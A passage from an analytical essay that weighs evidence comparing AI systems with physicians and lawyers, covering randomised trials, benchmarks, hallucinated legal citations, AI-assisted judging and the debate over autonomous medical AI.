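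A later trial changed how physicians worked with the model. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) gave 70 physicians the same six cases and a custom version of GPT-4. The physicians pasted in the whole case, so the model no longer depended on what they chose to mention. In one group, the AI gave its opinion first. In the other, the physicians answered first, and the AI then set out where the two assessments agreed and disagreed. The AI-first group scored 85%. The other group scored 75% before seeing the AI's answers and 82% after. The AI alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), which was not significantly higher than either group's score.

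The 75% may be a little low, since those physicians knew they could revise their answers later. But the revisions are encouraging, because scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Goh's team also ran a trial on treatment decisions, where there is often no single right answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), 92 physicians worked through five cases, such as what to do about a lump found by chance in a patient's lung. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted gain of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). Here the physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone, which scored 43.7%. They took about two minutes longer per case than the physicians without it. The rubric gave points for every reasonable action that a panel could think of, so a low percentage doesn't mean that a physician failed. It took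 no points away for wrong actions, and Goh and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians with GPT-4 may have scored higher simply by writing more.

One way to compare these trials is to ask how much of the AI's lead the physicians gained by using it:

| Task | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone | Share of the lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six diagnostic cases, ordinary chatbot | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
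| The same six cases, purpose-built assistant | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% | 58% or 83% |
| 302 journal cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Five management cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |

These shares are rough because the scores behind them have wide intervals. But the first two rows are based on the same cases and scoring scheme, and the share rose from about a tenth to more than half. Much of the loss in the first trial therefore seems to come from how the physicians used the chatbot rather than from human involvement itself.

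### What the public gained

When people without medical training used a model, their scores fell even further below the model's own. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each up to two of ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to say which conditions they were considering and what kind of care they needed, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website.

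When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who used the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. Their choices of care were no better or worse than the control group's.

In the transcripts, the models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left things out. In 16 of 30 conversations examined closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never supplied more. Users also often failed to pick the right suggestion from the replies. The replies contained 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and users' final answers were hardly more accurate than that. Small differences in wording could also change the advice.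 Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The 94.9% makes the models' own performance look better than it was. An answer counted as correct if any condition it named matched the doctors' list, even if the others were wrong, which favored longer lists. The models alone chose the right care only 56.3% of the time, and that choice matters more to someone deciding whether to call an ambulance.

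Exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for testing with people, did not predict these results. Models sometimes answered over 80% of licensing-exam questions about a condition correctly while their users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than the real participants did, and it did poorly on different scenarios than they did. This casts some doubt on any benchmark that uses a language model as the patient.

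The participants used the models in autumn 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. Newer models may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect them to score higher on benchmarks but doubt that users will necessarily benefit.

### Better notes, uncertain benefit

The most direct evidence about patients comes from Kenya, where clinical officers with three years' training provide much of the primary care. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. The tool uses GPT-4o to check what the officer types and offer advice unprompted. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an early study of the tool, found that officers with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

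Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the tool in a randomised trial (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They assigned 103 officers in 16 clinics to work with or without it and analysed 9,347 patients these officers saw between April and July 2025. An expert panel judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, although the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction of the difference probably changed because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without the tool and 90 saw one with it.

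The trial's results are therefore compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover within two weeks whatever the officer does, which leaves little room for any tool to improve outcomes. Failures were also rarer than the researchers had expected. They conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is still possible. They estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would require a trial with more than 100,000 patients.

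The effect on the records was much clearer. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that reviewers found the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the figure for treatment plans was similar. This could mean that the officers reasoned better or wrote better notes. The tool changed few of the actions that the researchers tracked. They found no clear difference in antibiotic prescribing for fever, new diagnoses of high blood pressure or care for malnourished children, though some of these groups were small. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the model.

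Officers often didn't fully follow the tool's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 visits in which it had raised its most serious alert and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in 19.5% of these visits and partly in another 57.3%. The experts considered 71.6% of the officers' responses unjustified. The trial can't show whether patients would have done better if officers had followed the advice more often, because no group of officers had to follow it.

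### When the advice is dangerous

Advice that is good on average still includes some that could hurt people, and a trial of this size would probably miss rare harms. The NOHARM benchmark was built to measure such errors. The worst of the 31 models tested gave potentially severely harmful advice in 22.2% of cases. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, NOHARM's makers listed 4,249 possible actions for its 100 cases and collected 12,747 expert ratings of their benefit or harm. The test can therefore also catch a model that fails to recommend something the patient needs, which a multiple-choice exam rarely does because the right answer is always among the options.

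The 22.2% is hard to interpret without a human comparison. Wu and colleagues also tested generalist physicians and found that the best models gave safer advice. NOHARM is therefore a reason to check each model before using it, not evidence that physicians are safer than AI. It also measures only the potential for harm in written advice. Actual harm in a clinic depends too on whether someone notices a dangerous recommendation or follows it without thinking.

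### Mammograms and the radiologists who read them

The best patient evidence for AI comes from medical imaging. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, Topol (2026) calls more accurate and complete reading of images AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far, and notes that randomised trials support this.

The strongest example is MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial of more than 100,000 women. Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work than in the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest.

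Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A better measure is the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, which include those that screening missed. In results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, there were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end of that interval was within the 20% margin the researchers had set in advance, so the AI-supported procedure passed the non-inferiority test. The trial did not show a reduction in these cancers, and its effect on deaths is not yet known. But a health service can act on this result, because the trial tested the whole procedure the service would use, including the radiologists.

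In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiologists are still in demand. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had about 50% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

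Hinton predicted that AI would read images better than radiologists, and concluded that hospitals would no longer need radiologists. The first claim has some support, since Bean and colleagues cite a study in which AI alone read chest X-rays better than radiologists did, whether or not the radiologists had AI's help. But radiologists also carry out procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the report. Following Hinton's advice would have made the shortage of radiologists worse.

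### Adoption has not waited for outcomes

Doctors have adopted other kinds of AI faster than Hinton's critics might have expected. In KevinMD's *Gradually then suddenly* (2026), Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, says that doctors now look things up in OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for doctors, instead of the reference site UpToDate. He also says that AI scribes, which write consultation notes, went from being experimental to being expected in two years. Neither tool has to beat a doctor at diagnosis to be useful. Patients use AI too, and surveys that Bean and colleagues cite suggest that one in six American adults asks a chatbot about health at least once a month.

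Some authorities now let AI act without a doctor approving each case. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. In support, Doctronic reported that its AI's treatment plans matched physicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases.

That is a weak basis for the decision. Scoring the AI by its agreement with physicians rewards it for repeating their mistakes and penalizes it for correcting them. The 500 cases also weren't renewals, where the danger lies in exceptions such as a new pregnancy or failing kidneys. The company's figure implies about four disagreements. Even if none of them was dangerous, the true rate of dangerous errors could be as high as 0.6% of patients. Utah's safeguard should produce better evidence, since physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system works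 alone.

National rules are less settled. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* reports that in August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration published a discussion paper that considered assessing medical devices that use generative AI much as physicians are assessed. Whether this is a good idea depends on which part of a physician's assessment the agency copies. AI scores are least informative on written exams. A much better model would be the years of supervised work with patients, in which trainees get more freedom as they improve.

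### The case for AI without doctors

The boldest claim based on these comparisons appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) in the same month. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla disagree with the American Medical Association (AMA) and with Wachter, who expect the best care to come from physicians who use AI. Their argument has four steps:

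1. AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will widen, because AI is improving while reliance on it erodes physicians' skills.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
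4. AI alone will therefore probably give better care than physicians, with or without AI, at these five tasks.

They expect such systems to be ready for some medical work by 2030. They do not claim that AI can replace surgeons or deliver babies.

Two of the four have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). In *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla discloses a stake in a primary care company his son helped found, where AI assistants work under doctors' supervision. So he may also profit from supervised AI, the arrangement that the essay expects to fall behind. These interests are a reason to look closely at which studies the argument relies on, though they don't refute it.

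Most of the evidence for the first step is of the kind tabulated in *Nature Medicine*. Medical Economics lists Google's AMIE, which specialists rated favourably for drawing out patients' complaints in 97% of simulated consultations, against 50% for physicians. It also lists Microsoft's diagnosis study, in which physicians could not consult books or colleagues. OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. These appear to be the same internists whose lists of ten diagnoses contained the right one 44.4% of the time, so the choice of measure explains part of the gap.

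One study in the essay did follow real patients. In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The task is narrow, but the trial measured results in patients, so it supports the claim about chronic disease better than any simulated consultation could.

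epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that the essay dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet the essay also relies on GPT-4's 92% in Goh's trial. This is less inconsistent than it sounds. If an old model beats physicians, a better one probably will too, whereas an old model's defeat says little about its successors. The same reasoning doesn't apply to how well physicians work with AI, which depends on the design of the tool as well as the strength of the model.

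### Does a doctor in the loop make AI worse?

The third step is the crux, because most people would expect a second pair of eyes to help. It is easy to work out when it does. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a physician checks every answer. The physician corrects a share *c* of the ten wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of the 90 right ones. Checking helps only if

10*c* > 90*s*, or *c* > 9*s*

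If an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, a physician who corrects half of its errors will still lower overall accuracy if they also change more than about 5.6% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is right in 99 of 100 cases, that limit falls to about 0.5%. As AI improves, checking every answer becomes harder to justify by accuracy alone.

The essay's main evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but gave worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. The essay attributes the teams' poor results to people's distrust of algorithms, which is strongest among highly trained experts.

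Goh's diagnostic trial fits this pattern well. The management trial and Everett's trial fit it poorly, because neither detected a difference between assisted physicians and the AI. They show that a good workflow can avoid most of the loss, but not that physicians add anything. The essay makes an exception for radiology, where it holds that people and AI still do best together.

Safety, as well as accuracy, is a reason to have a physician check the AI's answers. If one error in ten is dangerous, a physician who reviewed only the cases with dangerous possibilities could prevent serious harm without changing most of the AI's right answers. Average scores in the 106 experiments can't show whether physicians are good at this. Researchers could test it by giving physicians the models' advice on NOHARM's cases and asking them to correct it.

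### The replies from Whyte, Ranji and Wachter

John Whyte, who heads the AMA, rejects the conclusion. Landymore (2026), in *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper Finding AI Is Now Outperforming*, reports his objection that some of the studies are simulations and not blinded experiments. This contrast is mistaken, because a study can be both. The AMIE study was randomised and double-blind, but its weakness is that actors played the patients.

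Whyte also argues that the trial by Bean and colleagues contradicts the essay, since people struggled to get good answers from chatbots. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply in Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, that the participants were describing an illness they had read about, not their own. "The worst headache of your life" could therefore become "a bad headache", a mistake they say a person in pain would not make.

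This is a fair criticism of half of the result. It can explain why users gave the models too little information, though real patients may also leave things out because they are frightened or don't know that a recent flight matters. It doesn't explain why users ignored correct suggestions, and real patients would also have to choose among a model's suggestions.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler also cite Zeltzer's study of 461 real online visits, in which an AI questioned the patients and recommended treatment. Reviewers rated its recommendations above those of physicians who could see what the AI had recommended. The study is some of the best evidence for Emanuel and Baker-Butler's position because the AI gathered the facts itself. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, which appears to discuss the same study, points out that the visits were for simple complaints, mostly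 coughs and urinary problems. The AI also lacked the confidence to make a recommendation in 21% of cases, and a service without physicians would have to send those patients elsewhere.

Whyte also argues in Axios that diagnostic tests are not the whole practice of medicine and that nobody with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. The first point is right but doesn't conflict with the essay, which covers only five tasks. The second is a guess about what patients want, and many might choose an AI over a six-hour wait. The AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in the outcome too.

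Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician, makes a stronger objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians*. He draws on decades of attempts to improve hospitals by measuring what staff do. Some of those measures turned out to have little connection with patients' health. Taking a fuller history and following guidelines are measures of this kind, and they make up most of the evidence for the essay's first step. His example is the Kenyan trial, in which notes improved but treatment failure did not fall.

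Ranji's argument is stronger than his example, the Kenyan trial. The trial could not rule out a worthwhile benefit, and its best estimate was a reduction in failures. It also tested officers using AI, and many did not follow its advice, so Emanuel and his co-authors could cite it as a case of people holding AI back. But Ranji is right that the fourth step does not follow from the other three. AI could do all five tasks better without making patients healthier, if those tasks were not what had been limiting their health.

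Wachter accepts more of the essay than the other two do. He agrees that AI will often beat physicians when someone has already assembled the facts, and he expects it to learn to assemble them. But he objects that physicians do other things that patients value, much as a hotel doorman does more than open the door. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that doormen don't kill people, while physicians in the US make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. That figure shows how much room there is for improvement, but not how many of those patients an AI would have diagnosed correctly.

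Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who worked on Goh's trials, object on different grounds. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but argue that a person must still weigh the risks of treatment with the patient and take responsibility for the result. Accuracy scores cannot settle who is responsible when the treatment goes wrong.

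A trial could settle whether AI alone gives better care. It would randomly assign patients to a physician, a physician with AI, or AI with a physician on call for emergencies, and compare their health. According to Medical Economics, current liability and payment rules make such trials difficult. The Kenyan trial also suggests choosing a condition for which treatment makes a measurable difference within months. High blood pressure would be a good candidate because it is common, often badly controlled and easy to measure, and a trial could detect a useful difference with far fewer than 100,000 patients.

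## Law: from exam scores to legal work

A bar exam gives candidates the facts and a question about them, but a practising lawyer first has to find the facts, often from a client who leaves some out. The lawyer must also check that every authority (a statute or earlier decision cited to support an argument) exists and is still good law, advise the client, and answer to a court or regulator for mistakes. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 public defence professionals in the US and divided their work into five parts: investigating evidence, legal research and writing, supporting clients, appearing in court and planning the defence. The bar exam mainly tests legal research and writing. The interviewees saw the most use for AI in searching large volumes of digital records, and the least in court and in planning a defence.

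### The Vals reports

Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, has compared AI products with lawyers on tasks closer to legal practice. For its first report, in February 2025, law firms helped supply more than 500 samples of work such as summarising documents and redlining contracts (marking proposed changes). According to LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark* (2025), the lawyers received the tasks as ordinary client requests and did not know they were in a study. They therefore worked as they normally would, which is rare for human baselines. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that the lawyers came from Cognia, which provides outsourced legal services, so they may not have been typical of lawyers at the large firms that helped supply the tasks.

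At least one AI tool outscored the lawyers on four of the seven tasks. On questions about documents, the assistant from the company Harvey scored 94.8%, compared with 70.1% for the lawyers. The best tool tied with the lawyers on writing chronologies. The lawyers did better on redlining and on research in EDGAR, the database of US company filings. On the EDGAR task, they scored 70.1% and the only AI tool entered scored 55.2%. The tools were six to 80 times faster than the lawyers.

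Vendors chose which tasks to enter. LexisNexis withdrew from all but one of its tasks after Vals AI had written the report, saying that a product upgrade had made the results out of date. An automatic system graded the answers against reference answers. Vincent AI, vLex's tool, lost points for declining to answer when it lacked the data, although a law firm would much rather have a refusal than a made-up answer.

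The second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* on legal research, appeared in October 2025. Law firms wrote 200 questions about US law, with reference answers. Lawyers from one US firm had two weeks to answer them and could use any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing their source. The lawyers' answers averaged 69%, and the four AI products, including ChatGPT, scored between 74% and 78%.

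These lawyers had their usual databases, unlike the physicians in Microsoft's diagnosis study, so the AI products' lead is more informative about practice. But neither side could ask a follow-up question, and each question indicated which body of law to search. The AI products were on average clearly worse at questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. They also missed some professional context. One question was about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker in California. The lawyers recognised the language of securities trading and scored 100%, while some AI products treated it as a real estate question.

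The size of the AI products' lead is not entirely clear. Vals AI reports that they beat the lawyers on 150 questions by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers' wins averaged 9 points. Those averages imply an overall lead of at least 21 points, but the products' overall scores were between 5 and 9 points higher than the lawyers'. The 31-point average may reflect only the best of the four products on each question. The overall scores are a safer measure of the lead.

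Part of the AI products' lead comes from how the graders treated short answers. The lawyers scored zero less often than the AI products but lost more points for incomplete answers, which Vals AI attributes to their concise style. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits, the lawyers gave the general definition and one weak case and scored 18%, while the AI products explained the exceptions and scored at least 80%. A trade association asking this question would need to know the exceptions, so the longer answers were also better advice in this case.

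The scoring is more lenient about citations than a court, which could penalize a lawyer for filing an answer with an erroneous one. Accuracy counts for 50% of the score, citations for 40% and presentation for 10%. A correct, clear answer that includes an erroneous citation among the right ones can earn one of the three citation points. If points convert to percentages proportionally, that answer scores 50 + 40/3 + 10, or about 73%, which is above the lawyers' average.

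The report also covers only vendors that were willing to have their results published. Participants could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Vals AI discloses that one or more of the participants are its customers.

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark is a stricter test, with over 1,200 tasks and about 75,000 grading criteria. An AI agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion for that task. In mid-2026 the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1% of tasks, according to Blockchain News, which presents the result as a sign of how far legal AI lags behind people. Supporting that conclusion would require a human score on the same tasks. With about 62 criteria per task and independent errors, a system that met each criterion 96% of the time would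 pass about 8% of tasks, and a lawyer who met each one 99% of the time would still fail almost half. The models tested are also no longer the strongest.

### What law students gained from AI

Randomised trials measure how people work with AI, which law firms care about more than exam scores. The first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4 and graded the work blind. The students with GPT-4 were much faster, but their work was only slightly and inconsistently better.

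Newer tools improved quality more. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues gave upper-level law students OpenAI's o1-preview, Vincent AI or no AI. Vincent AI looks up legal sources before it answers, while o1-preview reasons at length first. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports that 127 students took part and that both tools substantially improved the work on four of six assignments. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of the six.

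The trial didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show how much the students contributed. It also can't show how much experienced lawyers would gain. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that Vincent AI increased speed most for lower-skilled students, which suggests that experts might gain less.

The tools also differed in how often they led students to cite or state falsehoods. According to the 2025 preprint of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, o1-preview introduced some of these hallucinations, while students with Vincent AI produced roughly as many as students with no AI. vLex advertised in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that its tool, Vincent AI, hallucinated less than humans, but the preprint's abstract supports only a rough tie.

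### Invented citations

Outside these trials, lawyers and litigants have repeatedly filed documents citing cases that do not exist. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a database of court decisions about such filings. It had about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, around 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It then grew by about five decisions a day. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the US, according to Vaquill (2026).

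The count is a minimum because it leaves out fake citations that nobody notices or that a judge ignores. beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* quotes Charlotin's explanation that the database tracks decisions in which AI produced hallucinated content, not every fake citation or every use of AI. The count can also rise because more people use AI or judges check more carefully, even if the tools are improving.

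It therefore can't give an error rate, which would require knowing how many filings used AI. It also doesn't show that AI is worse than lawyers at legal research, because it includes people who represent themselves, and in every case someone filed the document without adequate checks. It does show that invented legal authorities regularly get past the people who are supposed to catch them. Pfefferkorn points out in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

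High average accuracy offers limited protection because a legal brief contains many citations. If a tool invents one citation in 100 and each brief has 20, about 18% of briefs will contain at least one invented citation, assuming the errors are independent. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Newer versions may do better, but a lawyer still has to check each cited case. Any comparison of speed should include that time, but the Vals reports measured only how long the tools took to answer.

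### Default judgments in Los Angeles

Some legal work consists almost entirely of checking. When a company sues someone over an unpaid debt and the person does not respond, the company can ask for a default judgment. Court staff must then check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements, for example that the debt is not too old. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles have about four minutes per case.

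Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded. They then built an assistant based on GPT-4.1 that assesses each requirement and links its reasons to passages in the case file. In a randomised trial, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without the assistant and had up to ten minutes for each case.

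Across the seven requirements, the unaided students averaged 88% accuracy, the assistant alone 93%, and students with the assistant 94%. Students with the assistant also took 26% less time per requirement. They did at least as well as the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, although the difference was not statistically significant. Adding students did not appear to make the AI worse, probably because they could check a quoted passage much faster than they could search 55 pages for it. Emanuel and his co-authors argue that in medicine, adding people does make a superior AI worse. The students in this trial caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some that unaided students had avoided.

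The trial also shows that a human baseline can differ greatly from actual practice. The unaided students rejected eight of 11 cases with a defect that should have prevented judgment. The court had refused none of the requests for judgment that the researchers sampled, although six had such a defect. The students were less experienced than court staff but had more time and an explicit checklist. For a defendant who may lose wages over an invalid claim, the relevant comparison is with the court's four-minute review, which AI could improve on without matching an expert who has unlimited time.

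### Is it better judging to follow the law every time?

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran have tested models on decisions that require more judgment than checking a filing date. In *Judge AI* (2026), they gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experimenters had varied the precedent and made the defendant either a remorseful peacemaker or a man who mocked the tribunal. The judges gave precedent little weight and tended to favour the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o followed precedent whichever defendant the case described, as law students had done in another version of the experiment. The model would therefore score well against an answer key based on precedent but badly against one based on the experienced judges' decisions.

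In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the exercise with GPT-5 and a more ordinary dispute. A passenger seriously injured in a car accident is owed $750,000 for pain and similar harm. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska has no cap, so the judge must decide which law applies. A Wyoming court must follow a clear rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court uses a looser standard, applying the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the original experimenters took to be the state where both parties lived.

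GPT-5 gave the answer that the experimenters considered correct in all 200 runs. The 61 federal judges who had taken part in the original experiment did so 52% of the time. Their results varied widely between versions of the case:

| Court | What the law required | More sympathetic party | Judges who followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Cap | Injured passenger | 33% |
| Wyoming (rule) | Cap | Driver | 100% |
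| Wyoming (rule) | No cap | Injured passenger | 100% |
| Wyoming (rule) | No cap | Driver | 75% |
| South Dakota (standard) | No cap | Injured passenger | 54% |
| South Dakota (standard) | No cap | Driver | 75% |
| South Dakota (standard) | Cap | Injured passenger | 18% |
| South Dakota (standard) | Cap | Driver | 33% |

Posner and Saran doubt that all of the judges' departures in South Dakota were errors. South Dakota's standard lists several factors, including where the injury occurred, and the materials gave the judges arguments for departing from the law of the parties' home state. One judge reasoned that the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all taken place in Kansas. If such departures were a lawful use of discretion, the fairest comparison is the Wyoming rule. The judges followed the law 77% of the time under that rule, with its four versions weighted equally,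 so GPT-5's lead would be about 23 points instead of 48.

The Wyoming results still favour the model. Every departure from the rule there helped the more sympathetic party, which is hard to defend as a reading of the law. This could be chance, since the 61 judges were split across eight versions and the experiment as a whole found no significant effect of sympathy. The judges also had a 50-minute limit and no clerks or colleagues to help, so they may have made more mistakes than they would in court.

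A more sympathetic explanation is that the judges disliked the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%. Legal realists, who think judges also rely on their sense of justice and good policy, argue that such departures help the law develop and keep it acceptable to the public. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, after the experiment, because it violated the right to a jury trial.

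However, the Kansas court gave its reasons openly, while most of the judges' opinions in the experiment did not mention the cap's effect on the passenger's compensation. When a judge avoids an unjust rule without saying so, the parties cannot challenge the reasoning on appeal and other courts cannot learn from it. Following a clear rule, as GPT-5 did, is better judging than departing from it without explanation, because people in the same position get the same result. Where the law leaves room for judgment, agreement with the experimenters' answer does not measure quality. A better test would have experienced judges grade the reasoning without knowing its source.

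Consistency is also a disadvantage when the model is wrong. GPT-4.1 chose the law of the parties' home state every time, so it got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong. Human judges make different mistakes from one another, and some can correct others' mistakes on appeal. If the trial court and the appeal court both relied on GPT-4.1, the appeal court would repeat the trial court's error in every Wyoming case.

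The experiments also left out most of the work of a trial. The judges and models received findings of fact and both sides' arguments, so they did not have to decide which witnesses to believe. The results support the claim that current models can very reliably apply a stated legal test to a prepared file, but not that they could run a courtroom.

### Marketing, adoption and forecasts

Companies began using exam results to sell legal products almost as soon as GPT-4 appeared. In March 2023 the legal technology company Casetext promoted its assistant, CoCounsel, as running on the first language model to pass the bar exam. Pablo Arredondo, a co-founder of Casetext, co-wrote the bar exam study. The result was real, but the study tested GPT-4's answers to exam questions, not CoCounsel's work on a client's documents.

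Companies now also advertise results from more realistic tests. Alexi, one of the participants in the second Vals report, promotes its accuracy score of 80%, against 71% for the lawyers. That is a fairer basis for a sales claim than an exam pass, but buyers also need to know that the lawyers lost points for brevity. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext in 2023, now has experienced attorneys review CoCounsel's work on complex tasks. Alexander works for Thomson Reuters, so this is a vendor's test of its own product.

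Law firms have been interested but cautious. When the first Vals report came out, its project team told Artificial Lawyer that many firms distrusted vendors' claims and were tired of testing one product after another. Public defenders told Cheong and colleagues about other obstacles, including cost, office rules, confidentiality and poor tools. Posner and Saran report that some judges and arbitrators already use general-purpose models. The Los Angeles court helped design the default judgment assistant, and Worledge and colleagues want to test it there under more realistic conditions. They also warn that debt buyers may use AI to file more lawsuits, in which case courts could need such tools to keep up.

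Early forecasts of automated legal work rested on little evidence of this kind. In March 2023 economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate 44% of tasks in American legal jobs. They worked from a government database of occupational activities and assumed that AI could do those below a certain level of difficulty. Their estimate covers which tasks might be exposed to AI and doesn't measure how well any system did them. Chief Justice John Roberts predicted the same year that human judges would "be around for a while", which is probably right but too vague to test.

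Trial results are a better starting point, but they don't directly predict the effect on jobs. If AI halves the time needed for tasks that fill 40% of a lawyer's week, it saves 20% of the week, minus the time spent checking its work. The lawyer might use the saved time to take on more clients, or the firm might hire fewer lawyers, and no trial of student assignments can show which will happen.

### The FTC and the "robot lawyer"

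A regulator asked what evidence supported DoNotPay's claim of parity with lawyers. The company sold subscriptions, at one point for $36 every two months, to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". Its website advertised demand letters, contracts and lawsuits "at the press of a button", and displayed a quotation, attributed to the *Los Angeles Times*, that compared the product's abilities favourably with those of human lawyers. The quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a website that the newspaper ran for young people.

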